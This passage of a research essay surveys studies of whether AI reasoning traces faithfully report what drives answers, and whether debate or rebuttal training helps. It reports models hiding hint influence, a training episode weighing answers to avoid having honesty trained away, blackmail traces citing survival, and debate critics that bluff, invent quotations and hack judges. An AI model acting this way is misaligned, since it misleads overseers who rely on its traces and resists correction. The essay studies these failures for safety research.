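They applied each technique to both the truthful side and the false side, in two versions per story. With the four original debates, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

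The rewriting moved judgements towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

The average effect in ordinary debates may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. The longer speeches also included another supporting reason, so some of the people they persuaded may have been responding to evidence.

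A more serious limitation for the case about debate is that the opponent's speeches weren't updated to answer the rewritten version. An opponent who had read it might have exposed the fallacy or put the jargon in plain words. The study therefore shows that style can sway judges when nobody objects to it, but not whether a good objection would undo the effect.

Only 30% of participants who judged a rewritten debate correctly identified the rewritten side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Noticing the techniques may have protected them from being persuaded, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have decided against it.

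The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. On these figures, the judges were right about half the time overall, roughly what they would get by guessing between the two suspects. The study had no condition without an opponent, so it can't show whether debate made the judges more or less accurate.

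Among the 242 participants who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In the free-bus debate, the equivalent would be looking up how much of the bus company's income comes from fares. But people who had already spotted the decisive clue would naturally mention it, so telling other judges to look for such evidence might help less than these figures suggest.

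## Whether a well-defended trace is a faithful one

A good reply to the objection about service cuts helps the council decide about free buses, even if the reply played no part in the model's recommendation. But the model may have favoured free buses because the prompt mentioned that the mayor had campaigned on them, and come up with the reply afterwards. The council would then be reading a good defence of a conclusion the model had reached for another reason.

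### What faithfulness is

A reasoning trace is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, take a similar definition from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. Faithfulness differs from three other properties of a trace:

- Correctness: whether the steps are valid and the conclusion is true. A model can write out valid steps that it didn't rely on.
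- Completeness: how many of the influences on the answer the trace includes. Omitting a minor influence hardly affects faithfulness, but omitting the decisive one lowers it a great deal.
- Rebuttal coverage: a rater can score this without knowing anything about how the model reached its answer.

A trace can therefore be faithful or not, and well defended or not, in any combination. In these invented cases, the prompt mentions the mayor's support for free buses but the trace never does.

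| | Answers A, B and C | Answers only C |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model worries about service cuts, finds a national grant and recommends free buses because of it. | The model recommends free buses to help poorer riders, as the trace states, and never thinks of service cuts. |
| Unfaithful | The model follows the mayor. The trace cites the grant and has good replies on drivers and retraining. | The model follows the mayor. The trace argues that free travel helps riders and that retraining is cheap. |

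The two well-defended traces could be identical word for word, so the difference would appear only if the facts changed. Without the grant, only the faithful model would change its recommendation. If the mayor had campaigned against free buses, the unfaithful model might have defended fares just as well.

### Planted hints and altered traces

Researchers can't directly observe what produced an answer, so they change the prompt, the trace or the model and check the effect. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that biased models towards particular answers, and checked whether the traces mentioned them. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in reasoning models' prompts, and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often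 used a hint without mentioning it. Also in 2025, Tutek and colleagues changed the models themselves, training them to forget individual reasoning steps.

Planted hints can also produce traces like the one that follows the mayor and answers every objection. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie gave six small open-weight models questions in science, arithmetic and general knowledge, with and without a correct "user guess". They then read 180 traces from cases in which the model was wrong without the guess and right with it. Their percentages work out to 173 traces that did not acknowledge the guess, 87 of which still set out a valid derivation, so a reader who checked every step of those 87 would have found no error.

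The study is limited because one person classified all the traces and the researchers did not test whether adding an irrelevant sentence would also have changed some answers. The derivation may also have produced the answer after the guess pointed the model in the right direction. Richards and colleagues conclude only that such traces exist, not that they are common on ordinary questions.

### Probing the model before it writes

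If a model has settled on an answer before it starts its trace, its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, may contain evidence of this. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for it in three open-weight models with four to eight billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then with a hint towards each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag marking one option as correct.

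A response was "motivated" if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, and "aligned" if the model had chosen that option anyway. The researchers kept only traces that didn't mention the hint. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to tell motivated responses from aligned ones. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano the prompt, the full trace and the answer.

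A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole trace. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better, by a clear margin for the Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama. In a harder test, the early probes also had to separate motivated responses from those in which the model resisted the hint. Their AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen motivated case a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other kind, so guessing would give 0.5.)

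These results fit the idea that a model commits to an answer early and then writes a justification, but the early probe may be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision, since a model that is unsure of a question is probably easier to sway with a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features their probes rely on. They also found that probes could usually recover the hinted option even when the model had rejected it, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that it influenced the answer.

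GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger one might have read the traces better. But *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* describes nine tasks built around cases where reading the trace fails. Human reviewers and leading models with carefully tuned prompts often did no better than chance on them. Probes did not solve the problem either, since no single method did best on all nine tasks.

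### When the trace holds and the answer changes

A trace written to justify an answer at least supports that answer, but Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found traces that contradict the model's answer. They asked a model a question and then challenged its answer eight times without offering new evidence, for example by expressing doubt, appealing to experts or suggesting a wrong answer. In one exchange, Qwen3-32B had correctly chosen option C in a question about tonsils. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options in its trace and chose C again, but gave D as its visible answer.

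The researchers looked at where the model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one. They had Qwen3-32B itself read each trace without the question and identify the answer the trace reached. GPT-4o then reread 100 traces that Qwen3-32B had judged to reach the right answer even though the visible answer was wrong. It picked the same option as Qwen3-32B for 86 of them and a different one for only one. The counts in the last column are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

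| Questions | Qwen3-32B's thinking mode | First switches to a wrong answer | Trace still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 67 | 34 (51%) |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 179 | 23 (13%) |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 (15%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning channel creates the gap between trace and answer, but the percentages make thinking look worse than it is. On MT-Consistency, turning thinking on reduced the switches in which the written reasoning had also failed from 156 to 33, while those in which the reasoning was still right rose only from 23 to 34. Thinking mostly helped the model resist pressure, so mismatches between reasoning and answer made up a larger share of the remaining failures. The evidence from other models is thin because GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B switched answers only 9 to 21 times on each set of questions.

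In the mismatched cases, when the researchers asked for the answer immediately after the trace, the right letter was still the most probable next token 84% of the time. The error therefore seems to happen while the model writes its visible answer. Making the model rewrite that answer to match the trace did more harm than good, apparently because traces written under pressure contained both the user's suggestion and the right option.

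A trace with excellent rebuttal coverage may therefore not match the advice the council gets. If a councillor keeps insisting, without giving a reason, that free buses are reckless, a model could refute every objection to free buses in its trace and then recommend keeping fares. Anyone who can read both the trace and the answer can spot the mismatch, but most users see only the answer and perhaps a summary of the trace.

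### An argument that the model seemed to reject

An episode from the training of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is harder to interpret. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes the background, calling the same underlying model Fable 5.2. The model knew that the published answer to a question was wrong but suspected that the answer key still listed it as correct. It reasoned that training would reward an honest answer less than the expected one.

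Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card on an episode in which the model considered the argument that giving the expected answer would keep its honesty from being trained away. The model appeared to dismiss this argument, and then gave the expected answer. Anthropic did not judge the episode misaligned and saw no wider pattern of self-preservation, but it built a test for whether models protect their goals from training.

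If the argument about honesty drove the model's choice, the trace was unfaithful in dismissing that argument. But the model also expected the published answer to earn the reward, and that alone was reason enough to give that answer. We can't tell from a single trace which reason the model acted on, so a reader shouldn't assume that an argument has no influence on a model just because the model rejected it in writing.

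### The case for trusting traces

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that the 2023 experiments prove much less than people think, because altering a trace tests whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text describes the model's reasoning. In the essay's thought experiment, a machine takes over a person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and releases them just before they name the main language of Paris. If they say "French", they contradict the words before it, but their answer is true. A model that ignores an inserted mistake and gives the right answer is in the same position, yet the test counts it as unfaithful.

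Planted hints avoid this problem because the model writes its own trace. The essay's objection to them is that people also leave many influences out of their explanations. Zaman and Srivastava develop this point and argue that such traces may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) treats incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness, so the dispute is partly about what "unfaithful" means.

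The rest of the dispute is about evidence. In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiments, on three small models, at least 80% of the traces in every setting failed the hint test. When they replaced those failing traces with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. The traces therefore had some effect on the answers, even though they didn't mention the hint.

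They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. As an invented example, a model might give an option a probability of 0.2 without a hint. Adding a hint towards that option while keeping the original trace raises the probability to 0.5, so the direct effect is 0.3. Removing the hint but substituting the trace the model wrote with it gives 0.4, so the indirect effect is 0.2. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three models on all three sets of questions.

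This is good evidence that traces aren't always written purely after the fact, but it doesn't show that they report the reason for the answer. A trace could lead a model towards the mayor's policy by leaving out service cuts, and the indirect effect would be large because of that omission.

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues took traces that a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had written under the influence of a misleading hint it never mentioned. They copied the first few sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model ended on the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. In their full collection of traces, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Since "Wait" often introduces a second thought, the hint may have kept the model from raising some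 doubts. If something similar happens with policy questions, an undisclosed influence could reduce the number of objections in a trace while leaving every sentence in it reasonable.

Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that a model may omit a hint from one trace and include it in another because a single trace has limited room. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 0.9. But if all questions were alike, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would also score about 0.9, since 1 − 0.87^16 is 0.89. A council normally reads one trace, so it would usually see no mention of the hint from such a model. For the other two small models, the chance of a mention in 16 traces stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a tag or a visual marker, extra traces made little difference for any of the three.

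The critics have shown that a missing hint doesn't prove a whole trace worthless, but they haven't shown that a reader can find in the trace what decided the answer. According to the 2024 essay itself, traces are likely to be unfaithful where training creates pressure to hide the real reasoning. That pressure may not have to target the trace. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that rewarding outcomes can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning.

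### Deleting or reversing a rebuttal

Hint tests reveal whether a trace hides an influence that the tester planted. The planner has a different question, which is whether the reply about the grant made any difference to the recommendation. A tester could find out by changing that reply and nothing else:

1. Take a trace that states objection A and answers it with the grant. Cut it off after the reply, let the model continue 100 times, and count how often it recommends free buses.
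2. Delete the reply but keep the objection, and let the model continue another 100 times. If the model brings the grant back, resample from that point until it doesn't.
3. Replace the reply with its reverse, that no grant is available, and repeat.
4. Do the same with the reply about retraining, for comparison.

Suppose the model recommends free buses 90 times out of 100 with the reply in place. If the count is 88 after the deletion and 86 after the reversal, the reply made almost no difference. If the counts are instead 55 and 20, the recommendation depended heavily on the grant.

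The result of a small change would still need careful interpretation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interfering with single steps was uninformative because the model could recover the answer from other steps. The free-bus trace might also contain a passage about parking revenue that answers the same objection. Or the model may know that the grant exists and sensibly ignore the reversal, like the person who says "French". It would be better to reverse a claim the model can't check, such as an estimate of next year's parking revenue.

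The wording matters too. Macar and colleagues found that sentences the model itself might have written at that point affected its decision much more than sentences written by hand or borrowed from other traces, which had little effect. The tester should therefore sample continuations until the model produces a suitable reversal.

Nobody appears to have published this test for rebuttals, although researchers have tried most of its parts. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's effect by resampling the text that follows. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) changes the numbers in reasoning steps and calls a step "decorative" if it has minimal effect on the answer. Chen and colleagues replaced steps with incompatible ones and let the model continue, but they used only ten questions and measured whether the final answer was correct.

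Macar and colleagues ran the closest experiment, using a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Traces from four reasoning models included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The researchers removed these statements and resampled until nothing similar came back. The models' decisions barely changed, so the stated motive seems to have had little influence on the blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan changed the decisions more.

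They also inserted doubts and ethical considerations in the model's own words, and some of these insertions eliminated the blackmail. Those sentences resemble objections, so an unanswered objection can evidently change a decision in at least some traces. The experiment didn't include the other half of the rebuttal test, which is to remove the reply from a trace that already contains both an objection and a reply. Outside researchers could run that half on open-weight models now, but the developer would have to run it on models such as Claude, whose raw traces Anthropic doesn't release.

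## Whether training on rebuttal improves faithfulness

A model can answer every objection to free buses in its trace and still leave out the reason for its recommendation. Rewarding a model for replying well to objections might lead it to include more of what decides its answers in its traces. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a model was trained on rebuttal and its traces were then tested for faithfulness. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who trained models to debate but did not check their traces for faithfulness, and from others who trained models to disclose what influenced them but did not ask them to answer objections.

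### From good rebuttals to honest traces

The hopeful argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rebuttal has to be good to earn a high reward.
2. To write a good rebuttal, a model has to consider the objection.
3. A model that considers the objections to its answer writes a trace that reports its real reasons.
4. So rewarding rebuttals makes traces more faithful.

Training rewards a rebuttal for persuading the judge, which is a problem for the first premise. If the judge knows little about bus finance, a confident claim about a national grant may be persuasive whether or not the grant exists.

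A model may also work through an objection only to rebut it, without reconsidering its own answer. The order of turns in debate training makes this almost unavoidable, because the proposer has already answered when the critic speaks. A reply about service cuts can therefore affect only later recommendations, and only if training makes the model consider likely objections before it answers.

The third premise is the weakest. A model that favours free buses because the mayor does can still think hard about service cuts and report that thinking honestly, but omit the mayor's influence on its view.

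A more general difficulty is that faithful and unfaithful traces can be identical word for word. A reward calculated from the text alone must then score them equally, so it can't directly favour faithfulness. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that many failures are hard or impossible to detect by examining one response at a time. They treat a trace as faithful if it is consistent with how the model behaves on other inputs, which here would include a prompt without the mayor.

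Training on rebuttal could still improve faithfulness indirectly. Thinking of objections before answering may be the most reliable way to produce answers that survive criticism, and if so, training would favour models that do it. On hard questions, they would probably have to do some of that thinking in the trace, because current models need the trace as working memory, as Korbak and colleagues argue.

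### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Early work tested whether debate training helped the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time. A debater assigned the wrong answer has no reasons of its own for it, so the concept of faithfulness hardly applies to its arguments.

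In Kenton and colleagues' debates on mathematics problems, the proposer instead worked out its own answer, and the two sides split the judge's votes. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles, while the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. The researchers used the right answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded right answers directly.

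| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The known right answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. That is a gain of only two percentage points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the comparison, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

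The critic's larger benefit was more stable training. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer learned to insert commentary written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained such passages. The judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. With a critic, they stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer kept its peak accuracy. Developers who lack the right answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so stability matters more in practice than the two points.

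The critics also needed word limits. In early runs without them, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The limits prevented this, although at 150 words, the highest limit, the critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. A drawback of the limits is that a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

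Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when their instructions told them to confirm correct solutions. They learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped and to quibble over the wording of the problem. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. The trained critics may therefore have attacked some solutions they could have recognised as correct. If so, training made their criticism a worse guide to their own assessment, the opposite of what the hopeful argument predicts.

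### What the rebuttal turn added

The longer version of the game adds a rebuttal and trains the model on it directly. At each step, the training procedure picks the solution, the critique or the rebuttal at random. If it picks the rebuttal, the other two stay fixed, the model writes several rebuttals, and the judge votes on each resulting debate. The model then becomes more likely to write rebuttals like those that won the most votes.

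In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the extra turn did not help. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, training with a rebuttal worked best, followed by training with only a critic, then training with neither. The rebuttal recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by weakening the judge.

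The rebuttals were poor. Proposers turned to bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Critics facing the weakened judge had already learned to bluff, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution. Yet rewarding rebuttals improved the proposer's opening solutions, and the judge focused more on the mathematics when there was a rebuttal. The poor rebuttals count against the first premise of the hopeful argument, but the better solutions leave some room for the indirect route, in which a model prepares its answer for later criticism.

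Another result gives the indirect route some support. When the researchers instructed proposers to give wrong answers, accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak. Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. However, accuracy recovered in the same way without a critic, so the recovery isn't specific to debate. With the weakened judge, critics instructed to mislead kept inventing errors to the end of training.

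None of this measured faithfulness. The judge never saw the traces, and the only part of the reward that applied directly to them was a penalty for failing to produce one in the right format. A model that used its trace to work out how to sound convincing would have received the same reward as one that used it to check the mathematics, if the judge voted the same way. The researchers could still test the existing traces for faithfulness without a new training run.

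### Critics that learn to win

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, found a more extreme version of the same pattern. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, on competition mathematics with a much smaller Llama model as judge. The critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

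In one version of Wells and colleagues' game, the critic gave a final speech after the rebuttal. The critic learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalising a critic when the proposer shows that its criticism is spurious.

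The proposer's accuracy rose anyway. The judge still gave somewhat better solutions somewhat better odds, which was apparently enough for the proposer to learn from. These results come from a single run of each kind, and the researchers describe them as an illustration.

It is also unclear how much the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many speeches and selecting those that did best with the judge. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Adding an ordinary critic generally improved the accuracy of the selected solutions. Selecting the most effective of ten critiques, or selecting among rebuttals, added almost no further improvement.

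Adding a rebuttal turn helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. The rebuttal instructions included the line "You are forbidden from conceding", so a proposer with a wrong solution had to defend it. Gould and colleagues consider it unresolved whether optimising the critic helps, because their estimates became noisier as they selected more strictly. They also switched off the debaters' reasoning to save money, so there are no traces to test.

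One of their examples shows how a judge can reward a flawed argument for a true conclusion. A counter starts at the centre of a star with two points and moves at random along its lines, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves until the counter has visited both points. The right answer is 5, because the counter takes one move out, one move back, and three more on average. The program's formula gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and found no error in this case, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Gould and colleagues count this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail in this case, but the critic's answer was also wrong.

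Known answers allow a different reward. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, train critics to correct other models' answers instead of persuading a judge. Apart from a small adjustment for length, the learning signal is

2 × (1 if the critic's answer is right, otherwise 0, minus the share of first answers that were right)

If one of three initial answers is right, a critic with the right answer scores about +1.33 and one with a wrong answer scores about −0.67. If all three are right, a critic that agrees with them scores zero. A critic therefore gains most by being right when the others are wrong, and gains nothing by inventing errors. The method raised a small model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 39.9% to 41.9%. It needs an answer key, and none exists for policy questions such as whether a council should make buses free.

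Training a critic to persuade a judge is hard even when the correct verdict is known. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether that meant attacking or supporting the solution, the critic learned slowly, possibly because the judge was too noisy or changed its verdict too rarely. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that competition between debaters can be worse for learning than cooperation, and that small errors in the judge's feedback can do disproportionate damage. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on the prover-estimator form of debate and report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

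### Training on replies to reviewers

Debate training rewards a rebuttal for its effect on a verdict. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) describes RebuttalAgent, a model rewarded for the quality of the rebuttal itself. RebuttalAgent is built on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and replies to peer reviewers' comments. It first writes an analysis of the reviewer's stance, attitude, main concern and expertise, then a strategy, and then the reply.

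The model learned from 70,000 examples and then from a reward with four weighted parts. One part checks the format. For the other three, an earlier copy of the model scores the analysis and strategy, the reply, and how far the reply differs from stock responses. The score for the reply covers persuasiveness, clarity and the correct use of evidence. On automated measures, the finished agent did 18.3% better on average than the model it started from.

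Good use of evidence is part of that target, but the overall aim is to persuade. He and colleagues describe peer review as strategic communication, in which authors decide when to concede, when to stand firm and when to reframe a point. They also left out comments that only a new experiment could answer, so that the agent wouldn't learn to make up data. This is sensible, but the most serious objection to a paper is often a request for missing evidence. The agent therefore wasn't trained to answer objections such as "You haven't shown what happens to the timetable."

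The trained analysis might be faithful in a limited sense. If the model writes that a councillor cares mainly about traffic and that the reply should therefore stress traffic, the analysis may truthfully explain why the reply does so. It would still not explain why the model recommended free buses. In peer review, the agent never has to explain why it reached the conclusion it defends, because somebody else wrote the paper.

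### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Other researchers have made faithfulness the target. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it helps a reader predict what the model would have done with a different prompt. In the main version, the prompts differ by a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one answer. Each round of training has five steps:

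1. Take a question with two possible answers and add a cue.
2. Have the model answer with the cue and without it.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the question with its cue, the trace and the answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its trace to state the cue's influence accurately, with up to ten attempts.
5. Train the model to write traces that led to right predictions and to avoid those that led to wrong ones.

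This reward compares the trace with the model's behaviour on another input, which a score for rebuttal can't do. In the bus example, it would favour a trace that lets a reader tell whether the model would make the same recommendation without the mayor. It doesn't penalise the model for following the mayor.

Always reporting that a cue influenced the answer doesn't work either, because the report misleads the simulator when the model would have given the same answer without the cue. Hase and Potts score the result by multiplying the share of influenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies, then taking the square root. A simulator that labels every answer as influenced scores zero because it identifies none of the uninfluenced ones.

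Training raised this score for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The score also improved for cues that were not used in training. Training raised the score much more than instructions did, even when the prompt described the test.

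The gains were much smaller when the second prompt was a related question instead of the same question without a cue. On the logic questions and one set of ethics questions, the traces became slightly more informative. On the other two sets, predictions improved only because the answers became easier to predict. Training on cues also didn't carry over to related questions, so a model could learn to admit that it defers to professors without becoming more open in general.

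One example shows that a reasoning trace can be faithful without rebutting the objections to its conclusion. A user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut when her husband had said he was saving it, and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model noted her opinion but said it agreed because the offence was petty. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that people would typically judge it wrong. It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no.

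The second trace is more faithful, but its answer is much less well defended. It contains a good case against that answer, and the only reply is deference to the user. A reward for rebuttal would favour a trace like the first, which includes some argument for "no". Developers who want both faithfulness and rebuttal would have to reward both, or else get the model to stop deferring, so that explaining its answer no longer conflicted with defending it.

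### Cues that argue against an answer

The cues in those experiments recommend an answer, whereas an objection argues against one. The study's closest equivalent to an objection was a set of four cues that warn the model against an answer, such as a programmer's comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts had little success with these cues. For Qwen3-235B on general-knowledge questions, the score rose from 34 to 72 for cues that recommend an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues that warn against one.

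The warnings changed the model's answers nearly as often, 18% of the time against 22%, so the model was responding to them. Hase and Potts suspect the problem is negation, which language models have long handled badly. They call the result a failure to generalise in their summary, but in their account of the experiment they say they trained the model with the warnings. If so, the failure is more serious, because the model had the chance to learn to report such influences and mostly didn't.

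This result is discouraging for anyone who wants traces to show the effect of objections, but it isn't a direct test. A label of "incorrect" gives no reason, so it leaves a model little to discuss in its trace. The objection that losing fare revenue would force service cuts gives a model something to examine and answer, and its influence might be easier to describe. Nobody has yet reported the same training with real objections as the cues.

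### Making the answer depend on the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want information to pass from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, with no shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. A faithful trace then has three properties:

- Sufficiency: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
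- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace is incomplete if it never mentions the mayor but changing the mayor's view changes the recommendation, even when the trace stays the same.

The researchers tried four changes to the training procedure. The first stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the calculation of each update. The second leaves that calculation intact but blocks learning along the direct connections between prompt and answer. The third lets only the words of the trace contribute directly to changes in the model. The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to tolerate the disturbance.

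They tested these on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right three-quarters of the time. Under ordinary training, a small Gemma model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. All four changes made the hint appear in the trace much more often. In a second test, models had to repair faulty code and could earn the reward by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests. They learned to do this under every method. Under ordinary training, the traces almost never revealed the cheating, but three of the four changes made it much more visible.

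The method that learns only from the trace was then tested on hints the model had not seen in training. The model followed wrong hints about as often as one with ordinary training, but when it did, the hinted value appeared in roughly 90% of those traces. As with the doughnut, disclosure improved without much change in behaviour. On the arithmetic test, however, the method also made the model rely less on wrong hints.

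These models had between one and twelve billion parameters, and several of the measures only check whether a number or a piece of code appears in the trace. Making the answer depend on the trace also doesn't guarantee that the trace gives good reasons, since what it leaves out can influence the answer.

### Disclosure, usefulness and faithfulness

Training can also target monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect some property of the model's behaviour from its trace. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) have a model write several traces and answers to the same prompt. Before an adjustment for length, a trace's reward depends on how much more likely its answer is after that trace than on average across all the traces. If "free buses" has a probability of 0.9 after one trace and 0.3 on average, the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the model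 is equally likely to recommend free buses after every trace, the reward is zero.

In one experiment, training gpt-oss-120b for brevity had made its traces less complete and harder to follow. The new reward recovered 56% of the lost quality on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Anwar and colleagues report that such gains correlate with greater faithfulness. They avoid using a monitor's approval as the reward because rewarding a trace for how it looks can make it less informative.

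Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, come closer to training on rebuttal. They add information to a prompt, such as a contract clause or a suggested answer, and train the model to describe how it used the information or why it rejected it. Explaining why one rejects a consideration is much of a rebuttal. All three training methods generally made the role of the added information easier to detect.

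Fu and colleagues also show why detection rates are hard to interpret. Suppose a model recommends free buses in 80 of 100 runs when the prompt mentions the mayor, and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. The mention accounts for at least 40 of the 80 recommendations. Suppose a monitor finds signs of the mayor's influence in 48 of the 80. If exactly 40 were due to the mention, the monitor may have caught all of them, or it may have flagged all of the other 40 and caught only 8 of these. The true detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. In one of their tests, training raised a score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points and lowered the matching score for the lower limit by 6.22. They note that a trace can be useful to a monitor without faithfully explaining the answer.

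Better performance doesn't automatically bring faithfulness. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training on one set of logic problems made a model more accurate on them without improving its faithfulness scores. Rewards for correctness and faithfulness each rose when the researchers used them separately, but not at the same rate when combined. This weakens the case that training on rebuttal improves faithfulness indirectly, which assumes that better answers come with more honest traces.

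Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could train three copies of an open-weight model on the same questions: one with only a judge, one with a judge and a critic, and one that also has to write a rebuttal. They could then run each copy on new questions, with and without added cues and objections, and compare how often the traces disclose the ones that changed the answer. They would also need to report how often the answers changed, because a copy that had learned to resist cues such as the mayor's opinion would have less to disclose. Its traces could look more faithful even if it was no more open about the cues and objections that still influenced it.
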